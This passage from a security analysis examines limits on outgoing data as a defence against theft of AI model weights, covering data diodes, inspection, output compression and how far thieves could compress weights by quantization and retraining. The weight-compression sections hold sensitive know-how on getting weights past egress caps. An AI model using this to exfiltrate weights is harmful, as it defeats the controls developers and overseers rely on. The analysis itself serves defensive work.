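RAND has since published detailed proposals for two of its levels. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND expects developers could put in place within six to twelve months. RAND adapted the controls from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 Task Force also uses. A developer can follow that catalogue without adopting a hard limit on outgoing data, because the physical cap in the SL5 draft is an addition to NIST's text.

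RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) deals with Security Level 5 and is closer to Greenblatt's design. It proposes special buildings for running finished models, divided into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes. A data diode carries data in only one direction, for example because an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Greenblatt had been unsure how easy one-way cables would be, but RAND says developers could build these data centres today with proven technology.

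A diode on a cable that brings questions in blocks all outgoing data on that cable, which is better than any cap. But answers still have to leave by some route, and a diode pointing outward does not limit how much data passes through it. Diodes can therefore reduce the number of exits that need a cap, ideally to one. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software make these buildings unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

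### Could outsiders check a cap?

A government might want proof that a rival's most dangerous model cannot easily be stolen, or a company might demand the same proof from its competitors before agreeing to adopt expensive security itself. An inspector could provide this proof without seeing the weights, because a cable's capacity does not depend on the data it carries. The inspector could examine the hardware while all the data stayed encrypted.

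The closest detailed study is Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), though it addresses a different problem. It covers how countries that had agreed to restrict AI training could check that nobody was cheating. (Thiergart later became the lead author of the SL5 draft.) One method is to divide a data centre into groups of chips, called pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them. The pods could then run models to answer questions but could not efficiently work together to train a large model.

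The method relies on training needing far more traffic between pods than answering questions does. During training, pods repeatedly exchange corrections for every parameter, while a pod that answers questions sends and receives only text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 chips needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for ordinary training and about 85 kilobytes per second for answering questions, or 1.5 million times less.

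Newer training methods might reduce the bandwidth that training needs by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbit/s), which would make even the improved training about a hundred times slower but still leave enough bandwidth for the model's answers. They stress that the number is only an illustration.

Scher and Thiergart judge a cap on outgoing data to be highly feasible, needing less than two years of development. Inspectors could check the network equipment in person and leave security cameras to show whether anyone changed it afterwards. The inspectors would not need access to the operator's code. The main worry is a hidden connection between pods, which Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors could deal with.

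These methods would also work for a cap against theft, but with different numbers. Scher and Thiergart consider an example with 128 pods, each with its own 1 Mbit/s link. If every pod held a copy of the same 1 TB model and could send data outside, a thief could take a different piece from each, at a combined 128 Mbit/s, and finish in about 17 hours instead of the 93 days needed over one link. An inspector concerned with theft would therefore have to measure how fast data can leave the whole building, and could largely ignore the links within it.

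A cap of 1 Mbit/s in both directions would also make models slow to load. The 812 GB Llama model would take about 75 days to enter a pod. Scher and Thiergart propose equipment that occasionally allows a faster transfer, perhaps once every 48 hours. These transfers would seriously weaken the protection against theft unless the fast path carried data inward only, so the inspector would have to check the link's direction as well as its speed.

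The operator's motives would also be different. A country that secretly trains a forbidden model wants to defeat the limit, so inspectors have to expect deliberate deception. A developer usually wants to keep its weights from leaving, so an inspector would more often be looking for neglect, such as a forgotten management connection or a faster cable that someone installed to meet customer demand. This makes inspection easier, except where a government suspects the developer of planning to share the weights in secret.

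Inspections would also create a risk, because a rival's experts would have to come close to the equipment that protects the weights. The SL5 draft allows only people with its highest clearance to enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not work alone, so foreign inspectors would presumably need constant supervision. Placing a meter or slow transmitter outside the protected area would reduce the risk, since inspectors could examine it without going in.

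Scher and Thiergart suggest that security strong enough to keep a model in one data centre would also let outsiders monitor everything the model did by monitoring that building. This works only if the building holds every copy. Inspectors could confirm that a cable was slow, but could not tell from that whether someone had copied the weights to another site before the cable was installed.

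## How low can the cap be set while users are still served?

A developer cannot set the egress cap below the volume of answers that its customers need. If the model writes faster than the link can carry the text away, answers pile up inside and the service fails. For text, the lowest workable cap is roughly

lowest cap in bytes per day = output tokens per day × bits per token ÷ 8

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The cap applies only to the tokens the model outputs, not to those users send in.

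Traffic also varies over the day, and a link sized for the average would delay answers at busy hours. If the developer doubles the capacity, a thief can use the spare half without delaying anyone's answer. In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg suggests a limiter that allows short bursts but strictly caps the total over a longer period, such as a day. The calculations below leave out any margin for varying traffic, so a real cap would have to be somewhat looser.

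### Greenblatt's eight billion books

In his 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to picture a model in use on an enormous scale. He took GPT-4's weights to be 1 TB after compression and assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters. That put GPT-6, then two generations away, at 100 TB. He then supposed that it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the total would be

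800 trillion × 0.1 ÷ 8 = 10 trillion bytes, or 10 TB

A developer could then release all of those books and send out only a tenth as much data as the weights contain, so a cap on the lifetime total could rule out the theft.

Greenblatt also had a general reason to expect a model's total output to stay within a few orders of magnitude of its size. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers wanted vastly more text than the model was trained on, the developer would probably do better to spend more on training. He made an exception for smaller, cheaper models, which developers build for heavy use and which might generate far more data than their own size.

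The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic. In a small test with the Pythia family of open models, his colleague Fabien Roger trained a large model to answer instructions and a small one to imitate it, then measured how well the small one predicted the large one's answers. The answers took less than 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictably. At 1 bit per token, the eight billion books would take 100 TB, the same size as the weights.

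The 100 TB figure now looks high as well. Kimi K3, the largest of the open-weight models described earlier, takes up 1.56 TB. If a closed model were that size, even 10 TB of outgoing text could hold six copies of it.

### How much text developers send out

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day, so a cap that lets this text through would, on its own, delay the theft of a 1 TB model by about one day. He started from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At 2 bytes per token, he put this traffic at roughly 500 GB, but it is 2 TB. He then counted half of the tokens as output and assumed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. With the multiplication corrected, these steps give 4 TB a day, which reduces the delay to six hours.

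He suspected that half was too high a share for output, and a commenter on the post estimated it at about 10%. With that share, the corrected calculation gives 0.8 TB a day, so the original estimate may be about right.

OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave 7 billion a minute for Google's API. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that this had risen to about 22 billion by July 2026. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reported over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all of Google's products in May 2026. The table converts these counts into outgoing text, assuming 10% of the tokens are output and each takes 2 bytes.

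| Service | Tokens processed per day | Outgoing text per day | Time for 1 TB to leave at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB | 14 hours |
| Google's API, October 2025 | 10 trillion | 2.0 TB | 12 hours |
| Google's API, July 2026 | 32 trillion | 6.3 TB | 3.8 hours |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 21 TB | 1.1 hours |

At its July 2026 rate, Google's API would generate about 1.2 quadrillion tokens in a year. That is 1.4 times as many as in the eight billion books Greenblatt chose as an obviously extreme case.

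These figures probably overstate the problem. Companies count the tokens their models process, and The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly measure computing effort. Output could be well below 10% of the total. Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues who use AI agents and other tools, and found that they sent about 20 times as much data as they received. At that ratio, output would be about 5% of the total, and all the times listed in the table would double.

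The counts also cover all of a company's models, while the tightest cap only has to leave room for the strongest model's output. Pichai describes heavy demand for Google's cheaper Flash models, the kind for which Greenblatt made an exception. If the strongest model wrote a tenth of the text on Google's API, it would send out about 0.63 TB a day, and a thief limited to that rate would need 38 hours to take 1 TB.

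The reader who supplied the 10% also divided Google's traffic among ten data centres, a number he guessed, and got 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day. He assumed that traffic would double every two months, and so grow 16-fold in eight months. It grew only 3.3-fold in ten months, from 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, according to Google's *Q3 earnings call*, to 3.2 quadrillion the following May. Each of the ten data centres would send out about 2 TB a day, still within his range. But dividing the traffic helps only against a thief who controls a single data centre.

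Even the slower growth is a problem for the defender. Google's API traffic tripled in nine months, so the weights would have had to triple in size in that time to keep the delay constant.

### How a weaker model shortens the answers

A developer can lower the cap without turning customers away by using fewer bits for each token. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one with no other information takes about 17 bits, or roughly 2 bytes. Most of those bits are unnecessary, because only a few tokens are likely to follow any given piece of text. Greenblatt's design therefore uses arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. The predictions come from the weaker model, which both data centres hold.

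Suppose that a user asks when water boils and the strong model answers "100 degrees Celsius". The weak model gives "100" a probability of 0.5. Once it has seen "100", it gives "degrees" 0.8, and after that it gives "Celsius" 0.625. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it in proportion:

1. "100" takes the first half, from 0 to 0.5.
2. "degrees" takes the first 80% of that, from 0 to 0.4.
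3. "Celsius" takes the first 62.5% of that, from 0 to 0.25.

Every binary fraction that begins with 0.00 lies between 0 and 0.25, so the sender transmits just the two bits "00". The receiver runs the same weak model, divides up the interval in the same way, and reads off the token whose share contains the number at each step. Two bits have replaced about 50. (A real message would also have to mark where it ends.)

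Encoding a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. In the example, "100" takes 1 bit, "degrees" 0.32 and "Celsius" 0.68. A token to which the weak model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance would take about 10. The number of bits needed to send an answer therefore measures how improbable the answer was under the weak model. This also limits the method, because if the weak model could predict every word the strong model wrote, the answers would take no bits to send, but the strong model would not be worth protecting.

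The machine that compresses the text and the machine that expands it must compute exactly the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can corrupt all the text after the point where they occur. Earlier researchers mostly avoided the problem by compressing and expanding the text on one machine, but a developer sending text between two data centres cannot do that. The developer could install identical chips and software at both sites, or restart the code at intervals so that an error ruins only one block.

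Users also expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which requires many small messages, and these waste capacity. Greenblatt suggests combining ten tokens for each of 128 users into one message. At 0.1 bits per token, that message would hold 128 bits of text, but ordinary internet protocols would add a 320-bit header. He therefore proposes a new protocol for the link, with labels of only 8 or 16 bits.

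### How far real answers compress

Rinberg and colleagues tested arithmetic coding on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the weak model. They sorted the conversations into 50 topics. For each of ten topics, they trained a LoRA, the small add-on described earlier, to make Mistral-7B better at predicting text on that topic.

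Mistral-7B alone compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size. With the right LoRA the ratio fell to 0.09, and the receiver still recovered every word. A program that chose the LoRA using only the user's question did nearly as well, at 0.10. Role-play compressed the most, to 0.05, and general chat was among the hardest topics to compress, at 0.11. On WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the ratio fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

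In these experiments, a ratio of 0.09 means about 1.37 bits per token, roughly 14 times Greenblatt's 0.1. At that rate, his eight billion books would take 137 TB, more than the 100 TB he allowed for the weights. A lifetime cap high enough to allow those books could not rule out theft of the weights, even for a model as large as he imagined.

The LMSYS conversations date from 2023 or before, and a newer model's answers might be harder for a small model to predict. The paper's one comparison is reassuring. Mistral-7B, without any LoRA, achieved a compression ratio of 0.073 on solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's large model, to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. But mathematical solutions contain many stock phrases, so this may not hold for other writing.

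The ratio can fall further if the user doesn't need the original wording. Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer, and then compressed the result. The ratio was 0.039 for a single rewrite and 0.034 for the most compressible of ten. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but the ratio fell by only about half because the phrases Opus removed were predictable and already compressed well. Choosing the most compressible version hardly changed the accuracy. The researchers did not test whether readers found the short versions as clear as the originals, which would matter to a student who wanted an explanation.

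### Ten yes-or-no answers

The lowest ratios come from a method modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiment, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. Opus answers them from inside the protected area, and Haiku revises its solution. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so it only has to send ten bits. An average Opus solution to an AIME problem is 1,083 tokens long, or about 18,000 bits, which gives a ratio of 0.0006. For short Python programs the ratio is about 0.004.

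These ratios compare ten bits with a full answer, but the user may not receive an answer as good as Opus's. Rinberg and colleagues therefore took the problems that Haiku had got wrong and a larger Claude model had got right, and counted how many Haiku solved after the exchange. They report that Haiku solved 23–72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7–38% on the harder ones. They also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that no information came from Opus.

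| Benchmark | Problems | Solved after Haiku's own answers | Solved after Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
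| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The 72% comes from only 12 problems. Over all 557 problems, Haiku solved about 118 with Opus's answers and about 107 with its own (21% and 19%). Most of the improvement therefore came from making Haiku check its work, which requires no outgoing data or strong model. Geometry is the clearest exception.

The transcripts fit this reading. In 31% of the successful cases, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so it pointed out no mistakes. In another 37%, one or two answers exposed a specific error, such as a misread phrase in a word problem. On the Python problems, Haiku often asked about details such as type hints and missed the actual bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

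The test was also easier than real use, because Opus could see the correct solution when it answered the questions. A deployed service would not have the solution, so Opus would sometimes confirm a wrong step. The paper describes the control as the identical procedure, so Haiku may also have seen the solutions when it answered its own questions. In that case, the control overstates what Haiku can do alone, and Opus's contribution is harder to judge.

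*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* says that the method is not ready for use. The researchers would use a rewrite or ordinary compression whenever ten bits were not enough, and those longer messages would make up nearly all the traffic. If ten bits sufficed for half of all answers and the rest were sent at a compression ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.045, only a twofold improvement on ordinary compression. The average would fall much further if nearly all questions were easy enough for Haiku, but then the developer could let Haiku answer them without using the strong model.

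### What the ratios mean in days

Rinberg converted each ratio into the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from a developer that sends out 1 TB of text a day. The table shows his conversions, the exact results, and the results for the 6.3 TB a day estimated above for Google's API.

| Method | Ratio | Rinberg's figure | Exact, at 1 TB a day | Exact, at 6.3 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day | 1 day | 3.8 hours |
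| Weak model alone | 0.18 | 5 days | 5.6 days | 21 hours |
| Weak model with LoRA | 0.09 | 10 days | 11 days | 1.8 days |
| Brief rewrite | 0.03 | 20 days | 33 days | 5.3 days |
| Ten answers (Python) | 0.004 | 250 days | 250 days | 39 days |
| Ten answers (AIME) | 0.0006 | none given | 1,667 days | 263 days |

Most of his figures are sensible roundings, but his estimate of 20 days for rewriting is too low. He doubled the ten days from ordinary compression instead of dividing by the ratio. The measured ratios of 0.034 to 0.039 give 26 to 29 days.

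The ratios apply to text stored at about 2 bytes per token. An ordinary text file uses about twice as much because an English token averages around four characters, so multiplying the file's size by 0.09 would overstate the volume to be sent.

If a service has to return the model's exact words, these experiments support a factor of about 11 at best. That lengthens a theft from hours to days, which helps if staff can respond within a day or two. The 250-day figure depends on a method that still fails on most of the problems for which a user would need the stronger model.

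### Images, speech and video

Text takes up far less data than anything else customers ask for. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data an average user might receive in a day under four patterns of use, each adding something to the one before. The last two columns apply these estimates to the roughly 100 million daily users that the paper assumes.

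| Daily use per person | Bits per person | Total per day | Time for 1 TB to leave at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.24 million | 3 TB | 8 hours |
| Plus one image | 12.24 million | 153 TB | 9 minutes |
| Plus 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 3,030 TB | 28 seconds |
| Plus 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 115,500 TB | under 1 second |

The text figure is based on 8 bits per character. At 1.37 bits per token, ten pages a day for each of 100 million people would total about 114 GB a day, and with the cap at that level, stealing 1 TB would take nearly nine days. A developer who wanted the theft to take 30 days could serve about 29 million people ten pages a day.

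Sending each person a single image would cancel these savings. One image takes 50 times as many bits as ten pages of plain text, and about 1,300 times as many as the same pages after arithmetic coding. The estimates already assume that images, sound and video are compressed, so the developer can't make a comparable saving on them.

Brown and colleagues treated real-time video as a future use, but demand for generated video is already growing. In May 2026, Google launched Omni, which makes video from any kind of input. Pichai reported in July that the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen 40% since the launch.

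The developer can keep sound and pictures off the capped link by generating them elsewhere. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished media to users. The language model would send out only text, and another model outside the cap would turn it into sound or pictures. Half an hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 4,500 words, or about 216,000 bits as plain text. The same speech as an MP3 file takes 230 million bits, over 1,000 times as many.

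This works well for speech, where the words carry most of the content. It works less well for images, because a description of a picture leaves much of the detail to the outside model. It fails for a model that produces pictures or sound directly, because that output has to cross the link in some form. The outside model's weights would also not be protected by the tight cap, so the developer would have to accept the risk of their theft.

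### Agents and researchers

An AI agent may work for hours through the many steps of a task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, and it uses far more tokens than a person chatting. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), the heaviest user inside OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month. If a tenth of those were output, that person would receive 20 GB of text a month, and 50 such users would together receive as much data each month as a 1 TB model contains.

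Much of what an agent writes can stay inside the inner data centre. This includes its intermediate reasoning, as in the SL5 draft. Greenblatt also points out, in a post for Redwood Research, that when the model drafts several answers to choose the best, only the chosen one has to be sent out. The inner data centre would have to store the rest, because a later step may refer back to it. Customers could no longer follow the agent's reasoning unless the developer raised the cap for them.

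The saving also depends on where the agent works. If the customer's files are copied into the protected area, the agent can read, edit and test them there and send out only the finished changes. If it operates the customer's own computer, every command has to go out over the link as the agent issues it. Even then, the cap applies only to the smaller part of the traffic, because everything the agent reads is incoming.

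Researchers who need the model's output in bulk, for example to train another model, could work in Greenblatt's intermediate data centre. He would also subsidise outside customers with similar needs to move their work there. The data would travel only a short distance, but the link between the two buildings would need a much higher limit than the link to the outside. At 10 TB a day, a thief could copy a 1 TB model into the intermediate data centre in under two and a half hours. The only remaining barrier would be the limit on data leaving that building.

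## How much can the weights be compressed before they are sent?

Under a fixed cap on outgoing data, the time needed to send the weights is proportional to their file size. At 100 GB a day, Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take nearly 16 days to send, while a version a tenth of the size would take about a day and a half. Compressing the model's answers with arithmetic coding lets a developer lower the cap by a factor of about 11, but a thief who could compress the weights by the same factor would cancel that gain.

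How much a thief can compress the weights depends on how exact a copy the thief will accept. Lossless compression lets the recipient restore every bit of the original. Lossy compression permanently discards some information, so the recipient gets only an approximation of the model.

### Lossless compression

The usual 16-bit format for weights, BF16, writes each parameter in a kind of scientific notation. One bit records the sign, seven record the digits, and eight record the exponent, which gives the parameter's rough size as a power of two. Most trained parameters are small and similar in size, so a few exponents recur constantly. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that just seven of them cover more than 95% of the parameters in several well-known models. If common exponents get short codes and rare ones get long codes, the exponent takes about 2.6 bits on average instead of eight. A parameter then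 needs

1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits

and the file becomes about a third smaller. Developers often leave this redundancy in place because, as *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains, the chips' matrix instructions need numbers of a fixed length. Variable-length codes therefore help mainly with storage and transfer, and transfer is the thief's problem.

The saving is much smaller for models already stored at lower precision. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) covers compression of 16-bit models, *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 8-bit models, and *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (Heilper and Singer, 2025) includes a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1.

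| Stored precision | Model | Original size | After lossless compression | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Llama-3.1-405B | 812 GB | 551 GB | 32% |
| 8 bits | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 623 GB | 530 GB | 15% |
| 4 bits | DeepSeek-R1 | 395 GB | about 377 GB | 5% |

Heilper and Singer found that the 4-bit values looked almost random, so compression could not shrink them. Their 5% saving came entirely from the scaling factors, extra numbers that restore each small group of parameters to its proper magnitude. A 5% saving on Kimi K3 would shorten the 16-day theft by about 19 hours.

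Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim far more in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, reporting that some 4-bit formats shrink by a factor of 6 to 10. A tenfold reduction would mean that each parameter held only 0.4 bits of information. Rounding must then have made most parameters identical, and the model had probably lost much of its ability before compression. For the widely used formats that have a scaling factor for each group, Tan and colleagues find a reduction by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. That is still more than Heilper and Singer's 5%, but far too little to get around a cap.

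A thief who already has an earlier copy of the model may be able to send less data. Heilper and Singer took successive copies of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from its training run and compressed the difference between each copy and the next. The compressed differences were as small as 38% of a full copy. This is probably close to the best case for the thief, because two releases of a commercial model may differ by much more than neighbouring copies from one training run.

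### The precision of models released in 2026

How much a thief can shrink the file also depends on the precision at which the developer already stores the model. Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek V4 models, described earlier, take up a little over 4 bits per parameter. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) reports that Moonshot also released the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 at 4 bits, in a file of about 595 GB. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 16 bits. The makers of closed models rarely disclose the precision they use.

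Storing a model at 16 bits gives the developer little extra protection, because a thief can convert it to 4 bits with little loss of quality. Lee and colleagues tested Nvidia's 4-bit version of the Qwen model and found that its average over six standard tests fell from 80.3 to 79.0, with most of the loss in school arithmetic. A fourfold reduction is therefore routine, but it is less clear how far below 4 bits a thief can go.

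### Below four bits

Quantization moves each parameter to a nearby point on a coarse grid. The grid has 16 points at 4 bits and four at 2 bits. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the points −2, −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by one scaling factor per group of 128 parameters. With a factor of 0.01, the parameters 0.012, −0.017 and 0.003 would round to 0.01, −0.02 and 0. If the scaling factor takes up 16 bits, each parameter takes up 2 + 16/128 bits, or about 2.13.

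Information theory limits how accurate any such approximation can be. If the parameters behaved like independent draws from a bell curve with variance σ², then storing them in *b* bits each would leave an average squared error of at least

σ² × 2^(−2*b*)

Each bit removed multiplies this minimum error by four. It is 0.4% of the variance at 4 bits, 6% at 2 bits and 25% at 1 bit. Real weights have some structure that a good compression method can exploit, but the steep rise in error helps explain why small models fail somewhere between 3 bits and 1 bit.

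Researchers often measure the loss of quality from compression with MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25%. *GEMQ* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 15.7 billion parameters. Its score falls from 54.9 to 47.4 at 2.5 bits per weight, 28.6 at 2 bits and 24.1 at 1.5 bits, which is about the score from guessing. The larger Mixtral 8x7B falls from 67.9 to 50.3 at 2 bits, according to *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). *ProQuant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that existing methods often preserve the quality of generated text poorly at low bit widths.

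Very large models seem to tolerate more compression. Dadgarnia and colleagues reduced most of Kimi-K2.5's expert blocks from 4.5 bits per parameter to 2.13, slightly less than half. The quantized model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 89.3 to 76.6, but its score on a programming test rose from 61.4 to 69.4. The loss of precision is very unlikely to have improved the model's programming. The test may be noisy, or the sample text used to guide the rounding, which was mostly mathematics and code, may have favoured that kind of task.

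The choice of sample text matters. Dadgarnia and colleagues used a broader mixture of text on the next version, Kimi-K2.6, and lost only four points on GPQA Diamond (from 87.2 to 83.2) and two on AIME competition problems. Because the model had changed as well as the text, they ran a controlled test on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the broader mixture recovered six of the 13 points lost on GPQA Diamond. They left out some other tests of Kimi-K2.6 because the results were unstable, so the losses may not be this small for every kind of work.

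### What MMLU misses

Lee and colleagues applied four compression methods to Kimi-K2.5, all using the same format of 2.75 bits per expert parameter. The table compares the compressed models' scores on MMLU with their scores on two tests that require long reasoning.

| Version of Kimi-K2.5 | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (4.5 bits) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.7 |
| MoESQ, Lee and colleagues' method | 85.3 | 76.5 | 84.7 |
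| OBR | 82.5 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| SGPTQ | 82.1 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| JSQ | 71.9 | 13.4 | 7.3 |

Even with the best method, the model lost four points on MMLU, 13 on GPQA Diamond and 11 on AIME. The JSQ version scored like a mediocre but working model on MMLU, yet it solved almost none of the AIME problems. In 88% of its attempts it used all 65,536 tokens it was allowed, often because it had fallen into a loop. A small error at each step can ruin a solution that runs to thousands of steps, though it matters little when the answer is a single letter.

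This format is designed to run fast on Nvidia's chips. It sets half the expert parameters to zero and rounds the model's intermediate results, which a thief would not need to do. The losses might therefore be smaller in a file made only for sending. Still, a stolen model compressed for sending would probably lose more on long research or programming tasks than its MMLU score suggests.

### Files that need retraining before use

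All the methods above produce a model that can run immediately, because their designers want to serve users more cheaply. A thief can accept a file that does not work at first and repair it by retraining. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this allows the file to be. They compressed two small open models from Alibaba, retrained them, and compared the results with those of AQLM, a leading compression method for ordinary use.

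| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU after retraining | MMLU with AQLM | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Times smaller than at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | – | – | – |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 14 | 3.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 28 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | – | – | – |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
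| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| | about 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 11 | 2.7 |

The smaller model is the stronger evidence for the attack. At 1.15 bits it lost only 1.6 points, whereas AQLM reduced its score to the level of guessing. Retraining used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba originally trained the model. Brown and colleagues gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, and it scored 25.6, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed file rather than the retraining.

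Qwen2-7B did much worse, losing five points at 3.01 bits and 22 at about 1.5 bits. In the two larger files, the method scored within a point of AQLM. But Qwen2-7B received only 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of the training budget. A thief with enough computing power might recover more of the lost points by retraining the model for longer.

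Brown and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts ordinary web text, and found damage that MMLU scores do not reflect. Their measure is log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For Qwen2-1.5B, the loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits. Since e^(−0.41) is about 0.66, the repaired model typically gave the correct token a probability about one-third lower than the original did. At 0.58 bits, the probability was more than 60% lower. The model predicted text clearly worse even though it could still pick most of the right letters on a multiple-choice test.

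A frontier model would also be harder to repair than these two. The thief would need enough hardware to train a model with a trillion or more parameters, which takes considerably more memory than running it. Public text might restore general knowledge but would be less likely to restore skills the developer taught with private data or long training on reasoning tasks.

### The claims of 16, 100 and 160 times

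Brown and colleagues say that attackers could compress weights by 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure is roughly right for a model stored at 16 bits per weight, since compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it about 14 times smaller. But many developers already store their models at 4 bits, and compressing those to 1.15 bits makes them only about 3.5 times smaller.

The upper figure would require 0.16 bits per parameter. The smallest file for which they report an MMLU score uses 0.58 bits per parameter. It is 28 times smaller than the 16-bit original and scores eight points lower. They assume a slightly larger reduction, 32 times, when estimating how long a theft would take.

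Brown and colleagues also suggest that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They lacked the resources to run full capability tests on the Llama 3 models, and based the suggestion on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very small. But this error depends on how large the original weights are. If they are all close to zero, replacing every one with zero also gives a small error, and leaves a useless model.

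The formula given earlier makes 160-fold compression look doubtful. For independent bell-curve parameters stored at 0.1 bits each, even the best possible method would leave at least 87% of the squared error that comes from replacing every parameter with the average. Llama's weights would need a great deal of hidden structure for any method to do much better. Heilper and Singer's experiments showed little sign of such structure, because the 4-bit values looked nearly random, although their tests could have missed more complicated patterns.

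The claim that larger models compress better has more support. Brown and colleagues found that larger models in the open Pythia family had lower error at a given number of bits, though this measure has the weakness just described. Capability tests also support the claim. In Dadgarnia and colleagues' experiments at 2.13 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 5.2 points over five tests, and the 70-billion-parameter version lost 3.4. At about 2 bits, Kimi-K2.5 also remained useful, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored close to chance. These models differ in more than size, but the trend weakens a defense that relies on the number of parameters.

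For a file with as many parameters as Kimi K3, the different levels would give these theft times at 100 GB a day:

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time to send | Evidence that a model still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4.5 (as released) | 1.56 TB | 16 days | In normal use |
| 2.13 | 746 GB | 7.5 days | Trillion-parameter models, with losses on science questions |
| 1.15 | 403 GB | 4 days | One 1.5-billion-parameter model, after retraining |
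| 0.58 | 203 GB | 2 days | The same small model, with clear losses |
| 0.1 | 35 GB | 8 hours | Weight error only |

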